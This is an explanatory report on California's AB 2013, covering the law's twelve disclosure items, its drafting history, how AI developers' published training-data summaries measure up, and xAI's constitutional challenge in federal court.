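# California's AB 2013: the training-data transparency law from enactment to compliance

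## What the law requires and how its wording was settled

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is a California law that requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of the data used to train them. Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot or an image generator, that produces new text, pictures, audio or video resembling the material it learned from. Developers have often kept that material secret. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4's training set when it launched the model in 2023, citing competition and safety.

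Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced the bill on 31 January 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, one of 17 AI bills he signed within about a month, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* (2024). The next day he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. AB 2013 requires only disclosure, but it applies to developers of every size. They had until 1 January 2026 to post their first summaries.

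The law occupies two short sections of the Civil Code. Section 3110 contains the definitions, and section 3111 sets out the disclosure duty. A 2025 amendment, visible in the California Legislature's *California § 3111*, removed the word "be" from the phrase "not be limited to" and left the requirements unchanged. Neither section contains a penalty clause.

### Who counts as a developer

Section 3110, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), defines a developer as a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public. The law sets no threshold for revenue, staff, users or computing power, so a two-person start-up must provide the same summary as Google. It covers both free and paid systems, wherever the developer is located, as long as Californians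 can use them.

The law covers systems and substantial modifications released on or after 1 January 2022. A product from 2021 therefore seems to fall outside the law unless its developer has substantially modified it since.

"Members of the public" excludes a developer's affiliates (roughly, companies in the same corporate group) and a hospital's medical staff. Earlier drafts had referred to use by any "third party for free or for a fee". The enacted phrase is less clear because it leaves open whether businesses count as members of the public when a developer sells a tool only to them.

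The enacted law defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for the public, though published accounts conflict on whether it binds a firm that adapts somebody else's model. Substantial modification covers any new version or update that materially changes functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* (2024), also read the definition to include companies that modify systems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of disclosure laws, instead reports that late amendments confined the duty to a system's original developers, even where a third party later modifies it. The Assembly's August 2024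 analysis, reproduced on CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) page, contains the same statement, which the enacted definitions do not support.

The Assembly's analyst may have meant that an original developer need not describe data that someone else used later, which is true under the final text. Courts generally start from a statute's words and turn to committee papers where those words are ambiguous, so a firm that fine-tunes a model for public use would be unwise to rely on the analyst's narrower account.

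### Exemptions and timing

Section 3111(b) exempts a system whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", a term from California's consumer privacy law that covers detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and protecting people's physical safety. It also exempts a system whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, and a system developed for national security, military or defense purposes that only a federal entity can use. A general chatbot that a bank also uses to spot fraud still needs a summary, because spotting fraud is not its sole purpose. The public edition of a model that has a separate defense edition needs one too, because its use is not limited to federal entities.

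A developer must post the summary before it makes a system available, and again before it releases each substantial modification. The law leaves open what counts as a "material" change. A new model generation clearly qualifies, but the developer must decide whether a monthly update that makes a chatbot slightly better at arithmetic does too. The law does not require the developer to date the summary, keep earlier versions online or file a copy with the state.

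### The twelve items

Under section 3110, training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer. A summary limited to the data from which a model first learned would therefore be incomplete, since the datasets a developer used to test the model count too. Section 3111(a) then lists twelve items that the summary must cover:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets. The "or" gives the developer a choice: it can state where data came from without naming who owns it.
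2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose. For a coding assistant, that might be a sentence on why it learned from public code.
3. The number of data points in the datasets. General ranges are acceptable, and so are estimates for "dynamic" datasets, meaning ones that keep changing.
4. The types of data points. For labeled data this means the types of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam"; for unlabeled data it means "general characteristics".
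5. Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain. The developer need not identify the works or say whether it had permission.
6. Whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets. Sellers and prices can stay out.
7. Whether the datasets include personal information. The definition, again from the privacy law, covers anything reasonably linkable to a particular consumer or household, including names, email addresses and browsing history.
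8. Whether the datasets include aggregate consumer information: facts about a group of consumers from which nobody can pick out an individual. Individual records with the names removed do not count as aggregate.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. Removing duplicates and filtering out abusive text are typical cases.
10. The period during which the data were collected, with a notice if collection continues.
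11. The dates on which the developer first used the datasets in development. These can fall well after the collection period.
12. Whether the system used, or continues to use, synthetic data generation in its development. The developer may explain why it needed synthetic data but does not have to.

The list is a minimum, because "including, but not limited to" appears twice in the lead-in. Six of the twelve items begin with "whether", and most of those appear to require only a yes or a no.

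Item 12 concerns synthetic data generation, which Section 3110 defines as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition fits a hospital generating imitation patient records from real ones better than it fits a developer prompting one chatbot to write practice answers for another. Most people in the field would call those answers synthetic data as well.

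### The words left undefined

Three terms determine how much a summary contains, and the law defines none of them fully.

The law does not define "high-level," so the best guide to its meaning is the reason it was added. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the individual dataset descriptions required by the original bill were not necessarily proprietary, but a full set covering every dataset might let competitors infer exactly what went into a model. By that reasoning, a summary is high-level enough if a competitor could not use it to reconstruct the data mix. This limits how much detail a developer should give but does not establish a minimum.

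"Dataset" could mean a named collection, a category such as "books", or everything a company ever gathered from the web. The committee cited the example of LAION-5B, a public collection of images scraped from the internet, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory had identified 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material. If a developer names LAION-5B as a source, readers can look up that finding. They wouldn't know to do so if the developer wrote only "publicly available images", which arguably also answers item 1. The items also refer to "the datasets" collectively, so a developer can answer item 7 with a single "yes" for an entire training corpus, without showing which part of it holds personal information.

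The law only partly defines "data point." Item 4 explains what "types of data points" are, but the law doesn't specify the unit a developer must count under item 3. It might be a document, an image, a conversation or a token (the word or piece of a word in which language models process text). The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "data" and "datasets" broadly, as any item used in training. Its reasoning is that item 5 treats data as something copyright can protect, and US copyright protects creative expression, not bare data points.

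Oakland Privacy, a privacy group that supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that the law would need to prescribe a format for the disclosures if ordinary, reasonably tech-savvy people were to use them. Without one, it warned, developers might produce documents that only a trained engineer could follow. The enacted text prescribes no format and assigns no agency to write one.

### A worked example

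Suppose a retailer downloads an open model, whose trained parameters anyone may reuse, and fine-tunes it on 200,000 of its own customer-service chats. It then offers the resulting shopping assistant to the public. If the fine-tuning materially changed the model's performance, the retailer is a developer under AB 2013 and must publish a training-data summary.

The retailer can find most of the answers in its own records. It can say exactly where the chats came from (item 1), why it used them (2), what they consist of (4), that it did not buy or license them (6), how it cleaned them (9), when customers wrote them (10), when fine-tuning began (11) and whether it generated artificial chats to fill gaps (12). The data include aggregate consumer information (8) only if the retailer added something like complaint rates by region. If it held back some chats for testing, or ran the assistant on a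 public test set, those data belong in the summary too.

The data almost certainly include personal information (7), and deleting customers' names may not change that, because the definition covers information that could reasonably be linked to a person indirectly. For copyright (5), "entirely in the public domain" would be hard to defend, because a customer's message can be an original piece of writing.

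Ranges help with size (3). The retailer can report an exact count of 200,000 chats. If each chat has ten messages of 30 tokens, the same data amount to 2 million messages or 60 million tokens. Any of the three figures would be a fair answer as long as the retailer states the unit in the summary. A range or an estimate makes sense for the token count, or for any of the counts if new chats keep arriving.

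The law is less clear about the base model, which its original developer may have trained on trillions of tokens that the retailer never saw. Section 3111 opens by requiring documentation of data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests only the 200,000 chats. But subdivision (a) requires a summary of the datasets "used in the development of" the system, which could include the base model's data, since the assistant would not exist without it.

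The drafting history favors the narrower reading. The Senate inserted "by the developer" in June 2024, and the Assembly committee had already described the duty as providing information about the datasets that each entity itself used. The Legislature also dropped a rule that would have required a developer who merged datasets to make the same disclosures for the originals. This history doesn't settle the question, so a cautious retailer would describe its own chats in full, name the base model, and point readers to any summary the model's developer has posted.

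### How the wording was settled

Irwin presented the bill as consumer protection. She told the committees that consumers could use the information to decide whether they trusted a system, to "compare competing systems and services", or to guard against a system's weak points. She gave a more concrete motive in an interview for KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*. At a meeting of state legislators, she had heard doctors discuss using AI to dispense medication, and she wondered whether such a tool might resemble a drug trial that had enrolled only white suburban men. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared the disclosures to a list of ingredients, saying it is easier to learn what is in a dish by reading the list than by tasting the food.

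The bill's other supporters wanted the disclosures for different purposes. The Concept Art Association wanted consumers to know where and how AI companies were taking, using and selling their data, often without their knowledge. The California Labor Federation was concerned about software that makes hiring decisions or evaluates employees' performance, and argued that workers should know what data those judgments were based on.

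Industry groups objected mainly on grounds of trade secrecy and vagueness. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce testified that choosing which data to train on is proprietary expertise. In *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, the Transparency Coalition replied that the bill left training methods secret, and asked why companies that regarded their data as confidential announced every licensing deal. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said that the phrase "but not be limited to" left companies unsure what the law required, and the Chamber of Commerce called the definition of developer overbroad and vague. In its analysis, the Assembly committee conceded that the definition was broad but denied that it was vague.

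The Chamber of Commerce also objected that a buyer cannot tell from a model's training data whether it will perform well at a given task. This objection applies directly to Irwin's aim of helping buyers comparison-shop, and no amendment addressed it.

The bill's text changed considerably in response to the trade-secret and vagueness complaints. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) listed only five items for each dataset, plus synthetic data. Irwin's April amendments expanded the list to roughly its present length, and later rounds loosened individual items.

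| Subject | Earlier wording | Enacted wording | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall detail | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets | May 2024 |
| Size | The number of data points, with estimates for dynamic datasets | The same, but general ranges are acceptable | June 2024 |
| Merged datasets | Full disclosures for the original datasets | No such rule | June 2024 |
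| Content | A clear definition of each category, with format and sample values | A description of the types of data points | August 2024 |
| Cleaning | A description of any cleaning or processing | Whether there was any, and its purpose | August 2024 |
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI released since 1 January 2022 | August 2024 |

Some changes made the law stricter for developers. An earlier version of item 5 covered protected data "requiring the purchase or licensure of the data". A company might have answered no if it considered its copying fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. That phrase was removed, so developers must now state whether the data includes protected material. The June draft had also allowed developers of systems from before 2025 to rely on information "reasonably available" to them and, if they found none, to describe how they had searched.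 The August amendments removed that allowance, so the statute does not expressly excuse a company that has lost its records for a 2023 model.

The bill's supporters lost the most when it was limited to generative AI. Software that scores job applicants or predicts a patient's response to a drug usually generates no content, so the law does not cover much of what had worried the Labor Federation and Irwin herself. Excluding hospital medical staff from "members of the public" left out more medical AI. Even for the systems the law does cover, none of the twelve items expressly requires a developer to say which groups of people its data represent, which is what Irwin had asked about the medication tools.

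The concessions seem to have reduced opposition to the bill. The Senate's floor analysis of 28 June listed eleven organizations opposed, among them bankers, insurers and the Chamber of Commerce. The analysis of 20 August listed three: the Chamber of Progress, the Software & Information Industry Association and TechNet. The Assembly had passed the bill by 56 votes to 8 in May, and it accepted the Senate's version by 75 votes to none on 27 August.

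## What developers published, checked against the twelve items

The first California summaries appeared around the 1 January 2026 deadline. Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), knew of only two by mid-January, one from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and one from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have also posted summaries, as have smaller companies that sell image generators, music generators and writing tools.

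The documents are scattered because a developer only has to post its summary somewhere on its own website. OpenAI put its summary in its help center, Anthropic in an online portal for compliance documents, and Google on its Transparency Report site. Failing to find a developer's summary does not necessarily mean that none exists.

### OpenAI's statement, item by item

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in about 270 words. It has no headings, so a reader has to match its sentences to the twelve items. In the table, "answered" means OpenAI gives the fact the law requires, as generally as the law allows. "Vague" means OpenAI mentions the subject without stating the fact.

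| Item | What OpenAI states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, data accessed through partners, material from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data | Vague |
| 2. Purpose | Helping its systems understand language and the world | Vague |
| 3. Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | Answered |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content; nothing on labels | Vague |
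| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain | Vague |
| 6. Purchased or licensed | It partners with third parties to access some data | Vague |
| 7. Personal information | Some data "may include" it | Vague |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it | Vague |
| 9. Cleaning and its purpose | It processes data to improve performance and accuracy | Answered |
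| 10. Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing | Answered |
| 11. Dates of first use | 2021 | Vague |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes | Answered |

OpenAI addresses all twelve items but answers only four plainly. Some of the marks are debatable. "Trillions of tokens" could mean two trillion or 900 trillion, but OpenAI states its unit and the law accepts general ranges. Item 6 could as easily count as unanswered, since partnering with somebody to access data might involve a purchase, a license or neither. OpenAI nearly answers item 5 by listing public-domain material as one part of its data, which implies that the datasets are not entirely in the public domain.

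For item 11, OpenAI gives 2021 as the only first-use date. This cannot be correct for every dataset, because OpenAI states that it still collects data. OpenAI had already released GPT-3 in 2020, so 2021 presumably refers to the oldest systems that the law covers. A stronger answer would give a first-use date for each main group of data.

OpenAI's statement also doesn't mention test data, although AB 2013 counts testing and validation as training. Checking the statement against each item separately does not reveal this gap.

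OpenAI has a reasonable defense for some of this. The law asks for a "high-level summary", and Goodwin reads both early summaries as applying that phrase to each item separately. The law also has no exemption for trade secrets, so a developer that considers its data mix valuable can protect it only by writing in general terms. Goodwin compares the selection and handling of datasets to a "secret recipe". LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting a hard-won edge, but also gives weight to the public's unanswered questions about these products.

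That defense works best for sources and size, and is much weaker for the items that begin with "whether". A competitor learns nothing useful from a plain "yes" on personal information, since almost any large collection of web pages contains some. Saying "may" instead protects a developer more from plaintiffs than from competitors. Shen and colleagues observe that complying with AB 2013 can expose a developer to more litigation, which gives it a reason not to disclose fully.

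### Anthropic's document and Johnston's critique

Anthropic's summary is longer and has a numbered entry for each requirement. According to Goodwin, the company says it gathers public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, a program that visits and copies pages. Its other sources are nonpublic data from third parties, material from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data. Anthropic says personal information is "incidentally" present in its web data. It also says it uses tools to obscure sensitive data and further training to limit how much personal information its models repeat.

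Shen and colleagues rank this document as more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston compares it with OpenAI's and xAI's and also considers it the most detailed on many measures, but he argues that it falls short of the law's minimum.

His clearest example is the size of Anthropic's datasets, which the company puts at "billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia. Johnston thinks this is too low by a factor of between ten thousand and a million, and points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A more recent figure supports him. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, trained its first open model, Inkling, on 45 trillion tokens.

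Neither number comes from Anthropic, and the top of Johnston's range, about a quadrillion tokens, is a guess. Still, it would be very surprising if a leading model in 2026 had been trained on less than a trillion tokens. A buyer who accepted both summaries as accurate would conclude that OpenAI uses about a thousand times as much data as Anthropic, which is hard to believe.

Johnston also objects to missing dates in Anthropic's summary. For public web data, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's latest public model, and found no collection period. He found no first-use dates in the card or the summary. By his account, Anthropic doesn't answer item 11 and mostly doesn't answer item 10, which makes its document weaker on dates than OpenAI's two sentences.

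Anthropic states that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired data. Johnston objects that this is trivially true and that anyone could have said it before Anthropic released its summary. The law requires developers to disclose whether the information is there, so the company should have checked and reported the result. The same objection applies to OpenAI's uses of "may".

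Some of his other criticisms depend on facts that outsiders cannot easily establish:

- **Scanned books.** In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world", and it cut up and scanned the books it acquired. Johnston finds no mention of this in the summary. Anthropic might count purchased books as data from third parties under "commercial arrangements", a category the summary does include. In a separate privacy notice, Anthropic lists "physical texts" among the third-party datasets it may obtain. If so, the category covers the books, but a reader learns more from the privacy notice than from the document the law requires.
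- **Pirated books.** Litigation exposed Anthropic's downloads from collections of pirated books, including Books3 and LibGen, and the company faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data. The summary mentions none of these collections. Whether AB 2013 required it to depends partly on whether Anthropic used the copies to develop a system it released to the public, since the law covers data used in development and not everything a company has downloaded. Even then, "high-level" might excuse it from naming them.
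- **Audio.** Anthropic lists text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data, but no audio, although Claude has a voice mode. Johnston allows that separate speech software might explain this. The company's later description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 fits that explanation: Anthropic counts voice dictation as a form of text input.

Johnston also infers that an AI wrote the document. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified all of it as AI-written. Because Pangram's makers claim that it wrongly flags only one human-written text in 10,000, he puts the probability of AI authorship at about 99.99%. He confuses the share of human-written documents that Pangram flags with the share of flagged documents that people wrote, which also depends on how common AI-written documents are. If only one compliance document in 10,000 were AI-written, and Pangram caught all of them,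 people would have written about half of the documents it flagged.

AI drafting is surely far more common than that, so Johnston may well be right about how the text was written. But that doesn't affect whether the summary is adequate, because a company can check and correct an AI draft like any other. In another, more relevant experiment, he gave Claude the statute and asked it to write a deliberately vague policy for an imaginary AI company. The results resembled Anthropic's summary, with some nearly identical phrases. If a chatbot can produce much of the same text without seeing Anthropic's records, that text contains few facts specific to Anthropic.

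### Google and xAI

Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search, Ads and YouTube to Pixel phones and its Gemini models. Shen and colleagues quote Google as stating that its datasets "may include or reference" material under copyright, trademark or patent, and that it uses them "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". The second phrase covers licensed data, unlicensed data that Google considers fair use, and any mixture of the two.

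Google is a little more direct than OpenAI about personal data. It states that some of its datasets "include" aggregate consumer information "and/or" personal information, rather than that they "may include" it. But "and/or" leaves unclear whether the datasets contain one or both, and AB 2013 requires a separate answer for each. The statement's breadth is a bigger problem, because someone who uses only Gemini cannot tell whether the admission concerns Gemini or an advertising tool.

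xAI posted a summary even though it is suing to block the law. Johnston describes it as similarly vague to OpenAI's. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, likewise reports that xAI names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. Its link for the summary goes to a file named after xAI's frontier AI framework, so its description calls for some caution. For one of its models, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), written for EU law, at least shows which media, such as text or video, the company obtained from private third parties.

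### How other developers followed the first postings

Without a template, companies looked for examples to follow. The law firm Weil offered a questionnaire and draft form in *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025). Goodwin reported in January 2026 that many developers appeared to have been waiting for the large companies to post first, and called the OpenAI and Anthropic documents "early guideposts". Drawing on Goodwin's analysis, the trade publication PYMNTS predicted in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that these documents would set a de facto standard in which companies cover the law's categories but reveal little about their data.

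The prediction soon proved at least partly right. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), dated 20 January, has nearly the same title as Anthropic's document and shares several phrases with OpenAI's. For instance, both OpenAI and Midjourney say they "take steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in their data. The *AB2013 Statement* (2026) from Recraft, another image-generation company, is dated 2 July and follows Midjourney's eight headings in the same order. Its sentences on copyright and dates match Midjourney's almost word for word. Direct copying is the simpler explanation, though the two companies may have worked from a common template.

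Recraft adapted the wording it borrowed from Midjourney. It left out the reference to crawling the web and named only "publicly accessible repositories". It said that it trains on individual customers' content unless they opt out, but does not by default train on content from team accounts or its API. It also addressed aggregate consumer information, an item Midjourney had omitted. A company that models its summary on another's should check it against the statute.

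Midjourney discloses more than OpenAI on some points. It says it uses licensed data, and it claims fair use as the basis for training without permission on other data that may be under copyright. It also lists its processing steps, including removing duplicates and filtering out material at known risk of containing child sexual abuse images.

The music company Suno posted two documents. *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* covers its music and video models, and *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)* covers its models that produce speech. The table compares them with the image companies' summaries and Anthropic's.

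| Developer | Size | Collection began | First used | Personal information | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Billions of tokens | Refers to system cards for web data | Not given | Incidentally present | Yes |
| Midjourney | Billions of images, text and audiovisual content | 2022 | 2022 | May be present incidentally | Yes |
| Recraft | Billions of images and associated text | 2022 | 2022 | May be present incidentally | Yes |
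| Suno, music | Over 100 million audio files | 2023 | Shortly afterwards | Uses customers' content and activity data, but gives no clear yes or no | Yes |
| Suno, speech | Millions of audio files | Fall 2022 or spring 2023 | Shortly after spring 2023 | Mostly public material, which it says does not count | No |

Separate summaries give readers information that a merged one would hide. Suno used synthetic data for its music models but not for speech, and a company-wide summary would have said only that it used synthetic data. The speech document is also inconsistent about when data collection began, giving fall 2022 in one paragraph and spring 2023 in the next.

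Suno's answer on personal information in the speech document relies on an exception in California's privacy law, which excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. OpenAI, Midjourney and Recraft cite the same definition but say their public data may still include personal information. The summaries may therefore differ because the companies read the law differently, rather than because their data differ.

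QuillBot, which sells a writing assistant, organized its summary, *AI Models and Training Data*, as answers to six questions, none about when the company collected or first used its data. Its answers distinguish between kinds of data, which the larger companies mostly avoid. Under *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information?*, QuillBot states that public text, user data and synthetic data may contain personal information, but that its annotators remove any they find in the examples they label. Under *How was your training data acquired?*, it explains that its own models and other companies' models generated its synthetic data. QuillBot gives these details without naming a dataset, so a developer can be more specific than OpenAI and still write a high-level summary.

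### Revisions during 2026

AB 2013 requires a developer to post documentation before each substantial modification, but the summaries show few signs of regular revision. OpenAI's summary still contains the wording on copyright and personal information that Goodwin quoted in January. The page shows how many days have passed since the last update, but not what changed. OpenAI may not have needed to change anything, because a statement as broad as "trillions of tokens" can remain true through many new models. Midjourney's summary is still dated January. Recraft promises to update its statement before each substantial modification.

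Suno's music summary may have changed considerably. It lists users' content, "certain other licensed content" and some public instrument samples, but no music from the open web. Yet Suno had told a court that its training data included essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. In July 2026, Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* relayed a report by the news site 404 Media on source code a hacker had taken from Suno. One file recorded more than two million clips from YouTube Music. In September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*, Suno formally admitted in court that it had obtained audio from YouTube for training.

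In response to the July report, Suno's spokesperson said the company had already acknowledged, in "public filings and disclosures", training on music files from the open internet. The current music summary contains no such acknowledgment. Suno might have revised it since July; the page is labeled "Edited" but has no date. Suno might also have written the summary to describe only newer models, or the spokesperson might have meant other disclosures, such as the speech summary, which describes its sources in nearly the same words.

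In May, Suno also asked the court to seal the total number of audio files that record labels say it copied, according to Wieduwilt (2026), in *Suno asks a federal court to seal the number of audio files*. "Over 100 million" satisfies item 3 without revealing that number. The missing web sources are harder to defend. If they helped train the models that the summary covers, Suno has left out of item 1 a major category that even a high-level summary should include.

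## Enforcement and xAI's challenge in court

AB 2013 sets no fine and gives no agency the job of checking summaries. A developer that posts nothing, or too little, would most likely face a suit under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, even if that law has no penalty of its own. The Assembly's analysis of the bill pointed to this means of enforcement, and the state's Department of Justice asked for money to monitor compliance.

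The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue for a court order requiring the developer to post a proper summary and for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 2013 doesn't define what counts as one violation, and courts decide how to count them case by case. A missing summary might cost the developer $2,500, or far more if a court counted one violation for each Californian who used the system. A false summary carries an extra risk, because the Unfair Competition Law separately prohibits deceptive practices.

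Private plaintiffs would find it harder to sue. They must have lost money or property because of the violation, and they can win an injunction or their money back, but not damages. Someone who uses a free chatbot has paid nothing, but a subscriber could argue that she would not have paid had she known about the training data. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model would struggle because her loss comes from the copying, not the missing summary. Public agencies can be developers under AB 2013, but California courts do not let plaintiffs sue them under the Unfair Competition Law.

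As of January 2026, the Attorney General had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (June 2026) and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (July 2026) mention no enforcement since. But when xAI sued, California declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company.

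### The case so far

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The next day xAI posted its own brief summary. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, the company described this posting as a precaution that gave away no trade secrets, and saw a "material risk" that California would find it insufficient.

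A preliminary injunction would have blocked enforcement while the lawsuit was being decided. To get one, xAI had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal heard argument on 23 February and denied the motion on 4 March. But he rejected California's argument that xAI lacked standing (the right to bring the case). According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI had complied only in part and did not want to disclose more, and the state had given no assurance that it would not act.

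xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, took the case to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, as No. 26-1591. Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard argument on 18 November. The court had published no decision as of 28 November, Popular AI reported. AB 2013 has stayed in force throughout.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this property can include trade secrets. LawAI describes a trade secret as information that gives a company an advantage because the company has kept it secret from its competitors.

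xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. Its motion uses legal data as an example. Many developers might train on the courts' own websites, but one that also thought of a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, could build a better model. Rivals who learned of the source would copy it.

xAI argues that publication destroys a secret outright, so AB 2013 takes property however good the state's reasons are. It also argues that the law fails the looser test for regulations that reduce the value of property, under which courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. On expectations, xAI points out that it began developing models in early 2023, before Irwin introduced the bill, and that the law covers systems released since 2022. Sokhansanj agrees that this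 retroactivity could help xAI.

Bernal found the claim too abstract. A plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit must identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land, xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge on xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, so xAI can try again with specific details, which courts often allow companies to file under seal.

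Specifics may not be enough, because xAI must also show that AB 2013 would force it to publish them. In its motion, xAI treats the items on intellectual property, personal information and aggregate consumer information as a threat only if they require more than a "yes" or "no". Most of the claim therefore depends on the sources, purposes, sizes and types of data, for which the law requires a high-level summary and accepts ranges.

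Sokhansanj observes that the claim would weaken substantially if the Attorney General accepted the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted. xAI would then have to explain why a similar summary would harm it more than theirs harmed them. But accepting such summaries could weaken California's defense against the speech claim, where it has to show that the disclosures are useful to consumers. This may be one reason for the state to avoid issuing guidance while the case is pending, though it has not said so.

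### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, even about facts, so the government must justify a law that makes a company publish information. How strong the justification must be depends on which of three tests applies. The descriptions of the tests below follow Sokhansanj and Arnold.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Who favors it here |
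|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; laws rarely pass | xAI |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The interest is substantial, the law directly advances it, and the law is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome; most laws pass | California |

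Bernal began with strict scrutiny, the default in the Ninth Circuit for laws that require disclosure directly to the public. He then asked whether the summaries were commercial speech, which would allow a less demanding test. Commercial speech is traditionally defined as speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about an Oregon law on reporting drug prices, the Ninth Circuit had used a broader definition that includes information about an actual or potential transaction. Bernal held that the summaries likely fit this broader definition. His order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), gives the example of a consumer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on certain medical data.

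xAI's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which another of Elon Musk's companies won against California. That case concerned a law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because a company could not fill in the state's categories without revealing its opinions on contested political subjects. The judges suggested that a platform's existing terms of service might still be commercial speech.

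AB 2013 looks more like a requirement to publish existing terms of service. The number of tokens in a dataset is a fact, and the developer reports it in its own words. xAI's analogy to *X Corp.* is strongest for the items on how datasets further a system's "intended purpose" and why the developer cleaned them, since both require the developer to give reasons. But a reason such as "we removed duplicates to improve accuracy" is not a political opinion.

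The company also argues that California wants to influence what its models say, citing a phrase in the Senate's floor analysis about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that the words came from the California Labor Federation, not from a legislator or the statute, and that nothing in the text suggests a plan to steer models' outputs. But the same analysis also lists identifying and mitigating biases among the benefits of transparency, without attributing that point only to the Labor Federation. Still, a stated hope that disclosure will expose bias is very different from a rule about outputs, and none of the twelve items mentions bias.

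Bernal found that the disclosures were likely commercial speech, which left him to choose between the two more lenient tests, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He wrote that he might be inclined to call the disclosures factual and noncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside rules on misleading advertising. He therefore used *Central Hudson*. PPC Land mistakenly calls *Zauderer* the stricter test, and the law firm Jones Walker mistakenly reports that Bernal applied it.

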